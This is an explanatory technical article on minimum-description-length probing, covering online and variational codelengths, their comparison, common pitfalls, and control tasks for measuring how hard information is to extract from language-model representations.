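# Minimum-description-length probing as a measure of how complex a map between representations is

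## What a codelength measures that accuracy does not

Minimum-description-length (MDL) probing measures how hard it is to read a piece of information out of a neural network's internal activations. In the older technique it builds on, called probing, researchers train a small model to predict some property of the input from those activations, then report how often it is right. MDL probing reports a number of bits instead. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed the method for studying language models. Researchers still use it; for example, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes an MDL probe.

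Part-of-speech tagging is the standard example. In the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text, every word has one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. The word "love" can be either, so its tag depends on the sentence. Given a sentence, each layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each word. This vector is the representation, and the tag is the label. The probe takes the vector and returns a probability for each of the 45 tags. Researchers train the probe without changing ELMo.

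A probe's target can be another network's representation instead of a human-written label. One can give two networks the same sentence and train a map to predict the second network's representation from the first's. If the map predicts accurately, the two representations hold related content, but how closely related they are depends on how complex the map had to be.

Some networks may also contain a world model, an internal account of the environment with its own variables. Researchers use probes to look for signs of these too, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reruns one such test on Pythia-160m, a small open language model. A bridge is a map that expresses the variables of one world model in terms of another's. In physics, for example, one account of a gas lists the velocity of every molecule, and another gives the gas's temperature. The bridge between them is the short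 formula that computes temperature from average kinetic energy. Other bridges might be so long that the two models have little in common beyond the bridge itself. A bit count that distinguished short bridges from long ones would be useful, and part-of-speech tagging is the easiest place to see how such a count works.

### Alice, Bob and the labels

Voita and Titov set up the measurement as a communication problem. Alice has the representations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Bob has the same representations in the same order, but no labels. Alice wants to send him the labels exactly, in as few bits as possible, and the number of bits she needs is the codelength.

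Suppose first that Alice and Bob already share a trained probe, so both can compute $p(y \mid x)$ for every word. Alice can then give probable labels short codewords, and the best length for a label of probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A tag to which the probe gives probability 1/2 costs one bit. At probability 0.99 the cost falls to about 0.014 bits, and at 0.01 it rises to 6.6. (Fractions of a bit make sense because Alice encodes the whole sequence at once, and rounding then wastes at most one bit in total.) The probe predicts each label separately, so the probability of the whole sequence is a product and its logarithm is a sum:

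$$L_p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\log_2 \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss that practitioners already minimise when they train a classifier. Cross-entropy compares a predicted distribution with a target distribution $t$ through $-\sum_k t_k \log p(k \mid x)$. With a single correct label, $t$ equals 1 for that label and 0 for the rest, so only $-\log p(y \mid x)$ survives. Add this up over the dataset with logarithms in base 2, and loss and codelength are the same number. (Most software reports an average loss in natural-log units; multiplying by $n$ and dividing by $\ln 2$ gives bits.)

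Without a probe, Alice can use the uniform code, which treats all $K$ labels as equally likely and takes $n \log_2 K$ bits. The Penn Treebank training set has 950,028 tagged words, so its uniform code takes about 5.2 million bits. The compression ratio is the uniform codelength divided by the codelength Alice achieves. Voita and Titov measured a codelength of about 96,000 bits for ELMo's first layer, including the probe. This gives a ratio of roughly 54, though they report 53.06, about 2% lower.

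The uniform code is an easy baseline to beat, because a code based only on tag frequencies is already shorter. The English data in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) has 16 tags, so the uniform code uses 4 bits per tag. A code based on tag frequencies uses an average of 3.61. A compression ratio slightly above 1 may therefore be due to tag frequencies alone.

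So far Bob has had the probe for free. In practice he can't have it, since Alice fitted it to labels that he has not seen. If nobody charged for the probe, Alice could build one that simply stores every label, and then send nothing. The bill has to include it:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model}).$$

The first term is the model part and the second is the data part. A two-part code sends the model first, then the data encoded with it. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace it to a 1978 paper in which Jorma Rissanen also coined the name MDL for the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of the data. Under a two-part code, memorisation doesn't shorten the total codelength, because it only moves bits from the data part to the model part.

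Sending every weight in full would take up most of the codelength. The probe in Voita and Titov's part-of-speech experiment has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 2.07 million weights. At 32 bits each, the weights would take 66 million bits, more than twelve times as many as sending the tags with no probe. Practical codes instead use only as many bits for the weights as their required precision calls for, or skip sending them and let Bob train the same probe on the labels he has already received. If Bob does the training, the model part consists of the extra bits Alice sends while the probe is still poor, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) treats as the counterpart of $L(\text{model})$.

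### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy measures how often a trained probe's top-ranked tag is right. It doesn't measure how confident the probe was, how many examples it needed or how large it had to be. In Voita and Titov's experiment, probes on ELMo's first and second layers reached 97.5% and 97.3% accuracy, and which layer scored higher depended on the random seed. The codelengths were about 96,000 and 115,000 bits, and the first layer's was shorter for all five seeds they tried.

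In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) raise a deeper worry, that a high score may show only that the probe has learned the task, not that the representation encodes linguistic structure. They point out that when a representation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough labelled examples. For example, a vector that only identifies the word contains no grammar, but a probe large enough to store each word's usual tag will still score well, because most English words nearly always take the same tag. Hewitt and Liang tested whether real probes have this capacity by training them on random tags, and widely used multilayer probes learned these almost as well as the genuine ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the same concern about current work on interpreting models.

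Untrained networks can score well for much the same reason. Voita and Titov randomised all of ELMo's weights above the word-embedding layer, and a probe still reached 95.7% on a part-of-speech task, against 97.8% for the trained network. The embeddings kept their trained values, which helps. Random layers also preserve a word's identity in scrambled form, so a probe can recover the word and match it to its tag. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for BERT, a language model of the same generation as ELMo. It compared part-of-speech probes on each layer with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies, and only the middle layers scored statistically higher than the random ones. According to the paper, the remaining layers still contain the information, much of which is already linearly available in the word embeddings.

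A probe's final accuracy does not measure how much training data it needed. With plenty of examples, a probe can make up for an awkward representation. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), an untrained network fell far behind the trained ones once the researchers cut the probe's training data.

### Mutual information and the encrypted message

One could put the blame on accuracy as a crude statistic and switch to mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For a label $Y$ and a representation $R$ it is

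$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the average uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(Y \mid R)$ is what remains for someone who knows the representation. The link to codelengths is direct. If $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ is the probe's, the expected cost of one label is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Y \mid R)\right] = H(Y \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right].$$

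The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra codelength due to the probe's errors, and it is never negative. No probe can therefore bring the average codelength per label below $H(Y \mid R)$, or shorten it by more than $I(Y;R)$ compared with a code based only on the label frequencies. Mutual information sets this limit but does not measure how much effort it takes to approach it.

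The data-processing inequality makes mutual information unsuitable for comparing representations with their inputs. For any function $f$, $I(Y; f(X)) \le I(Y; X)$, which means that computing on data cannot add information about anything else. A network's layers are functions of its input, so no layer can hold more information about the tags than the raw sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues argue further that two different sentences will practically never give the same BERT vectors, so the mapping can in principle be inverted, and BERT's output must contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence. The same would be true of an untrained network that is equally invertible.

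Mutual information can be high even when it is unusable in practice. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a text and its RSA-encrypted version, with a public key that everyone knows. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text, so the ciphertext has as much mutual information with any label as the text does. Someone with realistic computing power learns next to nothing from it. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) adds that the obstacle can also be statistical, because two variables may determine each other perfectly through a relationship that takes exponentially many samples to verify.

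Whitney and colleagues also compare the measures using a curve of a probe's loss on new data against the number of examples it trained on. A conventional probing score is one point on this curve, at the size of the researcher's dataset. Mutual information corresponds to the curve's limit at infinite data, provided the probe is expressive enough. The codelength, when Bob learns the probe as the labels arrive, is the area under the curve from zero to $n$, which can differ greatly between two representations even if their curves have the same limit.

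### The case for the best available probe

Although Pimentel and colleagues derived the tie between BERT and the raw sentence, they argued that probing should estimate mutual information with the best available probe. By the equation above, subtracting any probe's cross-entropy from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on $I(Y;R)$, which falls short by exactly the KL term, the probe's own error. A weaker probe only loosens the bound. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question is a false choice, because a probe can learn the task only from information that the representation supplies.

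They also gave two arguments against preferring simple probes. First, memorisation is a large part of knowing a language, as in learning words, so a criterion that penalises it needs a justification. Second, the size of a probe is a poor measure of how easily information can be extracted. Counting layers, for example, helps little, because a network with one hidden layer can represent any function on the unit cube if it has enough units.

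Pimentel and colleagues' account of how much information a representation holds seems right, but their own measurements show a difficulty. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, on eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 probes and kept the one with the best validation loss. Since one can in principle recover the word from its BERT vector, BERT cannot contain less information about the tags than fastText does. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages, though only very slightly in Telugu. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty per tag remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of approximating the required functions from a finite training set. If so, the estimates depend on how learnable each map is as well as on what each representation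 contains, and a single number cannot separate the two.

They come close to this conclusion themselves. They grant that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract, note that hardly anyone had defined "ease of extraction" precisely, and recommend that the field pursue it instead of probe size or information. Some later work pursues both aims. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) picks the probe with the tightest information estimate, but it mainly studies structure, such as whether the information sits in a few neurons or is spread over many.

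One way to make ease precise is to limit the observer. Xu and colleagues fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors and define

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family achieves, without $X$ and with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only realistic language-processing functions, the ciphertext scores near zero and decrypting it creates usable information. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) draws the consequence for representations, which can hold more usable information than the input even though they cannot hold more Shannon information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply the same thought to whole datasets: the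 output of a good pseudorandom generator is indistinguishable from noise for any polynomial-time observer without the seed, although a short program produced it.

This repairs the encryption case, but the definition scores only the best member of $\mathcal{V}$ and leaves out how hard that member is to find. A codelength includes that difficulty. Under the definition, if $\mathcal{V}$ were large enough to include the right decryption routine and its key, ciphertext and plaintext would score the same, even if no feasible amount of training would ever single that routine out.

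A codelength depends on the learner. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) states that codes in which the receiver trains the model presuppose a particular learning algorithm, including its architecture, optimiser and initialisation. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the information that a model absorbs in such a scheme as operational and algorithm-dependent. Changing the learner can therefore change the codelength even when the representation stays the same. A codelength measures only how many bits it takes a particular learner to learn and apply the map on a particular dataset.

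## Computing the codelength with an online or a variational code

Two codes avoid sending every weight in full. Under the online code, which many papers call the prequential code, Bob trains the probe on the blocks of labels he already has. Under the variational code, Alice sends the weights at reduced precision. Voita and Titov computed each codelength with both. The online code needs only an ordinary probe and its training script.

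### The online code

Alice and Bob first agree on the probe's architecture, its training procedure and a random seed. The computation then runs as follows:

1. Shuffle the examples, and use the same order for every representation under comparison.
2. Choose the points $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ at which the blocks end. Voita and Titov end the first block at 0.1% of the data and double the share each time until it reaches 3.2%. The remaining blocks end at one sixteenth, one eighth, a quarter, half and all of the data.
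3. Send the first block with the uniform code, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label.
4. Train a probe on all the labels sent so far.
5. Encode the next block with that probe, and record its total log loss on the block in bits.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no labels remain, then add up the bits.

In symbols, with $\theta_s$ for the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_s$ examples,

$$L^{\text{online}}(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_s}(y_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}} \mid x_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}}).$$

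Bob doesn't need to receive any weights because he can compute them. Once he has decoded the first $t_s$ labels, he has everything Alice used to train her probe, including the seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training batches. He runs the same training, gets the same weights, and uses them to decode the next block. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used this code on entire image classifiers. They add that Alice can send the hyperparameters first, since they take few bits, and that the training needs an explicit stopping rule. A rule based on the loss on a development set works only if Bob has that set's labels. Alice and Bob can treat those labels as shared knowledge or take the development set from the examples whose labels Alice has already sent.

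In practice, the researcher computes the codelength without transmitting anything, by training the probes, testing each one on the block that follows its training data, and adding up the losses. Each label after the first block is therefore scored by a probe that wasn't trained on it, so memorising labels doesn't shorten the code unless the same examples recur in later blocks.

Voita and Titov's schedule also takes little compute. The ten probes that encode blocks train on between 0.1% and 50% of the data, and these shares add up to about 100%, so one pass for all ten takes about as long as one pass for a single standard probe. The first block is small, which limits the number of bits spent on the uniform code. On the Penn Treebank, it contains about 950 words and takes about 5,200 bits, roughly 5% of the total for ELMo's first layer. Retraining more often would usually shorten the code,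 because better-trained probes would encode the labels, but it would take more training runs.

### An example with 1,024 labels

The following numbers are invented. Two representations, A and B, have the same 1,024 binary labels, and the blocks end at 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. The uniform code would take 1,024 bits.

| Labels in the block | Labels used for training | A: bits per label | A: bits | B: bits per label | B: bits |
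|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 0 | 1.00 | 64.0 | 1.00 | 64.0 |
| 65–128 | 64 | 0.50 | 32.0 | 0.95 | 60.8 |
| 129–256 | 128 | 0.30 | 38.4 | 0.85 | 108.8 |
| 257–512 | 256 | 0.20 | 51.2 | 0.60 | 153.6 |
| 513–1,024 | 512 | 0.15 | 76.8 | 0.25 | 128.0 |
| Total | | | 262.4 | | 515.2 |

Suppose that a final probe, trained on all 1,024 labels, reaches 0.15 bits per label on either representation. Judged by their final probes, A and B are tied. Someone who already had the final probe could send the labels in 1,024 × 0.15 = 153.6 bits, so this is the data part for both. The rest is the model part, which comes to 108.8 bits for A and 361.6 for B. (One can measure the final loss on the training labels or on new ones, and with noisy labels the choice matters.)

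The table also shows where the difference arises. Encoding labels 257 to 512 takes 115.2 more bits for B than it would with the final probe, compared with 12.8 more for A. B's probe is still learning the map when A's has nearly finished.

The first block contributes 54.4 bits to each model part, which is half of A's model part. This amount depends on the block's size and not on the representation, so it doesn't affect the difference of 252.8 bits between the two model parts. Including the block does lower their ratio from 5.6 to 3.3, so it is safer to report differences.

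### Retraining after every label

One can retrain a small enough probe after every label. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* defines its MDL score this way. A highlight explanation scores each word of a prompt by how much it influenced a language model's answer. In one test, the researchers gave a model a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training, and recorded whether its answer came from the passage or from its training. They then trained a probe to predict the answer's source using only the five highest scores that an explanation method gave to words in the passage.

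The study reports the online codelength divided by the number of instances. With two possible answers, the uniform code uses one bit per instance, which makes the score easy to read. The researchers also computed mutual information between the scores and the model's behaviour, but considered it prone to overfitting because it doesn't penalize complexity. The two measures showed similar trends. For two of the four explanation methods, integrated gradients and attention weights, about 91% of the uncertainty about the answer's source remained. The study doesn't split the total codelength into a data part and a model part, so it doesn't show whether a poor score comes from missing information or from a map that is hard to learn.

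### The variational code

A two-part code needs a rule for rounding the weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over weights, and round each of the $m$ weights to a precision $\epsilon$. Sending the weights $\theta$ then takes $-\log_2(\alpha(\theta)\,\epsilon^m)$ bits, and halving $\epsilon$ adds one bit per weight. At full precision most of these bits would be unnecessary, because many weights can change considerably without affecting the predictions.

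In a variational code, Alice learns a distribution $\beta$ over the weights instead of a single setting. It is narrow for weights that have to be exact and wide for the others. The codelength is

$$L^{\text{var}}(\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)}\right].$$

The first term is the model part, which measures how far $\beta$, the learned approximation to the Bayesian posterior, is from the prior. The second is the data part, the expected log loss with weights drawn from $\beta$.

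For example, a single weight might have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training leaves the weight at its prior, describing it takes no bits. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 takes 2.6 bits, and narrowing it to 0.01 takes 5.9. Moving the mean from 0 to 1 adds only 0.7 bits. Most of the description length in this example comes from precision, which explains how a probe with millions of weights can have a short description.

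Alice has to send particular weights, which takes more bits than the formula counts. The bits-back argument, which Hinton and van Camp applied to neural networks in 1993, justifies the difference. Suppose Alice also has an unrelated file of random-looking bits to send, and she uses bits from it to draw weights from $\beta$. She sends Bob the weights, using $-\log_2(\alpha(\theta)\,\epsilon^m)$ bits, and then the labels. Bob now has all of Alice's training data, so he can repeat her training and recover $\beta$. From $\beta$ and the weights, he can work out which bits she used for the draw. This gives him $-\log_2(\beta(\theta)\,\epsilon^m)$ bits of the other file, which Alice can subtract from the number she used to send the weights. The precision $\epsilon$ cancels, leaving $\log_2(\beta(\theta)/\alpha(\theta))$. The average of this quantity over draws from $\beta$ is the KL term.

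Variational inference, a standard family of methods in Bayesian statistics, maximises the evidence lower bound, which is this sum, the codelength, with the sign reversed. A researcher can therefore use the codelength directly as the probe's training loss. The resulting codelength depends on which distributions $\beta$ can represent. A common choice gives each weight an independent normal distribution, which ignores any dependence between weights.

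### Pruning the probe

Voita and Titov trained their variational probes with a method from *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (Louizos, Ullrich and Welling, 2017). The method gives all the weights leaving a neuron a shared scale, with a prior that favours scales near zero. If a neuron contributes little to the predictions, encoding its scale precisely would not shorten the total code, so training lets the scale become mostly noise. The researcher then removes the neuron and all its weights. Louizos and colleagues set the cut-off for removal by eye, which they found easy because the neurons usually fall into two well-separated clusters. For the neurons that remain, the spread of $\beta$ determines how many bits each weight needs.

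Their smallest test network classified handwritten digits and had layers of 784, 300 and 100 units. Pruning cut these to 278, 98 and 13 units, and the remaining weights used 8 to 14 bits each instead of the usual 32. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 1.8%. On ELMo's first layer, pruning cut Voita and Titov's part-of-speech probe to 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units, leaving about 40,000 of its 2.07 million weights.

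Louizos and colleagues tried two priors for the scales, and only one of them defines a code. The log-uniform prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, and Grünwald and Roos warn that such priors can't be used directly to compare models. With this prior, each scale adds an arbitrary constant to the KL term. The constants cancel if two representations have the same number of dimensions and the probes start from the same architecture, but not if the probes have different widths. The other prior, based on the half-Cauchy distribution, is proper and adds no such constants.

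### How the two codes compare

The online code takes less work because it does not change the probe or its loss function and only repeats the training on growing subsets. For the variational code, Voita and Titov had to replace the probe's layers with Bayesian ones, change the loss and train for 200 epochs so that pruning could take effect. Louizos and colleagues report that the training can settle in poor solutions. They got better results by limiting the standard deviations and using a warm-up phase.

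Both codes give upper bounds, because a cleverer code might always do better. Under strong assumptions, which include a true model within the family and a fixed number $d$ of identifiable parameters, theory predicts that they should agree for large $n$. Blier and Ollivier cite the standard result that the two-part, Bayesian and online codelengths all approach

$$n H(Y \mid X) + \frac{d}{2}\log_2 n$$

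up to a constant. Neural networks don't usually meet these assumptions. With 2.07 million weights and 950,028 labels, the second term alone would be about 20.5 million bits, more than 200 times the codelength that Voita and Titov measured for ELMo's first layer.

Blier and Ollivier measured a large gap between the codes on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour photographs, and both have ten classes.

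| Code | MNIST (thousand bits) | CIFAR-10 (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 | 89.0 |
| Online | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The paper gives the two variational figures for MNIST in different places. The result is surprising because variational training directly minimises the variational codelength, whereas the online code uses networks trained in the ordinary way.

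Part of the gap comes from the choice of networks. Blier and Ollivier reported the best network for each code, and the best ones for the variational code were small. On CIFAR-10, the best network for the variational code classified fewer than 67% of the test images correctly, compared with 93% for the best network for the online code. This doesn't explain why large networks had poor variational codelengths. The researchers suggest that the optimisation may have been imperfect, that independent normal distributions may be a poor fit to the true posterior, or that even the exact Bayesian codelength may be longer than the online one. They doubt that the prior was the cause, since they tried several with similar results.

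Voita and Titov found no such gap. For ELMo's first layer, the variational codelength was about 85,000 bits and the online one 96,000, and the variational code was also slightly shorter for the other two layers they tested. They suspect that the gap in the image experiments came from the particular variational method used there. This is plausible, since their own method, Bayesian compression, uses a more flexible distribution. But their probes also had an easier task, because they started from the representations of a trained language model, whereas Blier and Ollivier's networks learned from pixels. Voita and Titov's experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.

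The codes also agree less well than Voita and Titov's summary suggests. On two of the seven tasks in their second set of experiments, recognising named entities and classifying relations, the variational code favours ELMo's first layer and the online code favours its second. These differences are small, but the codes disagree more on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code takes 56,800 bits for the trained network's second layer and 54,300 for an untrained network's, so the untrained one looks slightly better. The online code reverses the order, taking about 55,000 bits for the trained network and 65,000 for the untrained one. A ranking that only one code supports therefore deserves little weight.

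The variational code's pruned architecture shows roughly how large the map has to be, while the online code's losses show how many examples the probe needs to learn it. The online code seems the better default because it is simpler and doesn't require a prior over the weights. The variational code is worth the extra work when the aim is to find out how large the map is.

### What the online code's model part measures

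A variational code has a separate term for the model, but an online code does not, because every bit Alice sends is used to encode labels. The model part of an online code is instead what remains of the total codelength after subtracting the codelength of the labels under the final trained model. Blier and Ollivier interpreted this remainder as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. The preprint *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* tries to make this interpretation exact.

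The preprint starts from a weakness of two-part codes. They give the length of the model explicitly, but the result depends on the code and precision chosen for the weights. The online code avoids both choices, so the question is how its remainder, which the preprint calls the regret, relates to the length of the weights.

To define that length, hold the inputs $X$ fixed and imagine all the labels that might have come with them. Training on each possible set of labels produces a distribution $T(\theta \mid X)$ over the final weights, and a code matched to this distribution gives the weights a length of $-\log_2 T(\theta \mid X)$ bits. The theorem states that, on average over datasets,

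$$\mathbb{E}\left[L^{\text{online}} - \hat{L}\right] \;\ge\; H_T(\theta \mid X) - H_T(\theta \mid X, Y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_{\text{online}})\right],$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the final model's log loss on its training labels. The first entropy is the average length of the weights. The second is a bits-back refund for randomness in the training, and it is zero if the training is deterministic. The last term is never negative, and it measures how far the online code's predictions $Q_{\text{online}}$ fall short of the true label distribution $P$. The model part is therefore an upper bound on the length of the weights, and it can be well above that length if the early probes predict badly.

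The theorem assumes that the final model gives the training labels at least as much probability as an ideal observer would, knowing only the inputs and the final weights. According to the preprint, this typically holds when a model fits its training labels almost perfectly and many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. It fails when the model underfits, or when the weights nearly determine the labels. Nobody can check this condition directly for a realistic network.

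The condition seems hard to meet when training is deterministic and at full numerical precision, because changing a single label will normally change the final weights a little. The weights would then identify the labels, so the final model would have to predict every training label with certainty. A small probe trained on noisy labels is far from certain. So for most probing experiments, the theorem supports the idea behind the model part more than it guarantees any particular number.

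The preprint's experiments don't depend on the condition. Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training loss and test loss. Of a further 99 networks trained on the harder CIFAR-100, three had a negative regret, which can't be a length. All three had underfitted badly, with training accuracy below 25%. In a probing experiment, a negative model part likewise suggests that the final probe hasn't trained properly.

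### Common faults and their signs

Log loss is very high for confident mistakes. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of one in a million, encoding that label takes about 20 bits, as much as 20 binary labels under the uniform code. If the probability is zero, the codelength is infinite. Grünwald and Roos note that this can happen when the probabilities of discrete outcomes are estimated by their observed frequencies. After three heads in a row, tails has an observed frequency of zero, so a code based on that frequency can't encode the first tail. They recommend smoothing. Adding half a count each to heads and tails gives tails a probability of 1/8, so encoding it takes 3 bits.

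A neural probe never gives a label a probability of exactly zero, but it can come close after overfitting a small block. The sign is a block whose loss exceeds $\log_2 K$ bits per label even though the probe's accuracy on it is well above chance. Stopping the training earlier usually helps. Another option is to mix 1% of the uniform distribution into the probe's predictions. With binary labels, this limits the codelength of any label to about 7.6 bits and adds at most about 0.015 bits to it.

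Overconfidence lengthens the code most in the early blocks, where a large probe has very few examples to learn from. Blier and Ollivier call the result a catch-up phenomenon. On CIFAR-10, their best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after about 1,000 examples, but its total codelength did not become shorter until 5,000. They address this with switching, in which Alice encodes each block with whichever available model does best on it and tells Bob which one she used. This cut the CIFAR-10 codelength from 45,300 to 34,600 bits. Switching between copies of one network trained for different numbers of epochs did almost as well, at 34,900 bits. With at most ten epochs to choose from, Alice needs only about 3.3 bits per block to tell Bob her choice.

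Setting block sizes as fixed percentages makes the problem worse on small datasets. Voita and Titov's relation task has 19 labels and only 6,851 training examples, so the first probe trains on about seven examples (0.1% of the data), which can't cover most of the labels. For ELMo's embedding layer, the online codelength was 38% longer than the variational one on this task, but 4% shorter on part-of-speech tagging, which has two million examples. Other causes may contribute to the difference, but a larger first block is an easy precaution.

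Duplicates make the codelength too short. If an example in a late block also occurs in an early one, the probe can recall its label without having learned a general rule. The count of bits is still correct, but it understates how hard the map is to learn. Near-duplicates cause the same problem. For example, words from one document share names and topics, and shuffling word by word spreads them over all the blocks. One test is to compute the codelength again with all copies of an example in one block, or with whole documents shuffled instead of words. If the codelength rises sharply, the probe was relying on repeats.

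The codelength also depends on the order of the data, since the order determines which examples the early probes learn from. A NeurIPS reviewer of Blier and Ollivier's paper worried that without reshuffling, a network might learn rules that hold only for one order. The reviewer gave no evidence that this happens, but it is easy to check by repeating the computation with several shuffles. If the codelength varies as much between shuffles as between representations, the comparison of representations is inconclusive.

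Random labels can be used to check a code for mistakes. Blier and Ollivier show that if each label is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, then with probability above 99.9% no code can save more than 11 bits over the uniform code, whatever the size of the dataset. Ordinary training can still fit such labels perfectly. When they tried a variational code on MNIST with random labels, the codelength settled at the uniform value and the KL term fell to zero. An online code that saves substantially more than 11 bits on random labels must therefore contain a mistake, such as training a probe on the block it is about to encode. The check won't reveal duplicate examples, because each copy gets its own random label.

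## Control tasks, selectivity and untrained networks as baselines

If every example gets its own random label, a probe has nothing to learn, so these labels are a good test of the code. Testing the probe requires random labels that it can learn only by memorising, and Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to provide them.

### How to build a control task

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang assigned each distinct word in the Penn Treebank one random tag, drawing the 45 tags at about the frequencies they have in the real data. A word kept its tag in every sentence, so "love" might always be tagged as an adverb. Grammar and context don't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify the word from its vector and recall that word's tag. It can only guess the tags of words that never occurred in training.

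Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A highly selective probe predicts the real tags well but can't memorise arbitrary ones.

They built a second control for dependency edge prediction, the task of finding the word that a given word depends on grammatically. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules, which were to always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The table gives their results in per cent for ELMo's first layer, with 1,000 units in each of the probe's hidden layers.

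| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real dependencies | Random rules | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for dependencies) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding hidden layers to the probe raised tagging accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by more than 20 points on random ones, so the extra capacity served almost entirely to memorise. On dependencies, hidden layers also raised accuracy on the real task by three to five points, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a multilayer probe may be the better choice there despite its low selectivity.

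They then tried to make the multilayer probes more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did little for selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units worked much better. For the probe with one hidden layer, this lowered accuracy on random tags from 92.8% to 80.6%, and accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also raised selectivity on tagging. Voita and Titov point out that these two remedies account indirectly for probe size and the amount of training data, which codelength already includes, the first in the variational code and the second in the online code.

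### Codelengths for random tags

In 2020, Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment, measuring codelengths. They used the probe with two hidden layers, which had low selectivity, and did not change its settings. Layer 0 is ELMo's word embedding, which is the same in every context. Each cell lists the real task first and the control task second.

| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (thousand bits) | Variational code (thousand bits) |
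|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

On layer 1, accuracy on real and random tags differs by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so selectivity is negative. The real tags still have the shorter codelength, and Voita and Titov found the same order with ten different probe settings.

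They claim that the control codelengths are at least twice as long as the real ones. This is true of layers 1 and 2, but on layer 0 the ratio is only about 1.75 for the online code and 1.64 for the variational one. The likely reason is the data part of the codelength. A context-free embedding can't show whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, so even a perfect probe would need bits to encode the tags of ambiguous words. The control task's random tags are never ambiguous, so a perfect probe would need almost no bits for them.

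Measured by the weights left after pruning, the map for the random tags is more than seven times as large as the map for the real tags on both layer 0 and layer 1, even though the ratio between the total codelengths is much smaller on layer 0. On layer 1, the pruned probe for the real tags had about 40,000 weights. The one for the random tags had about 307,000, with 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units. On layer 0, the figures are about 17,000 and 127,000.

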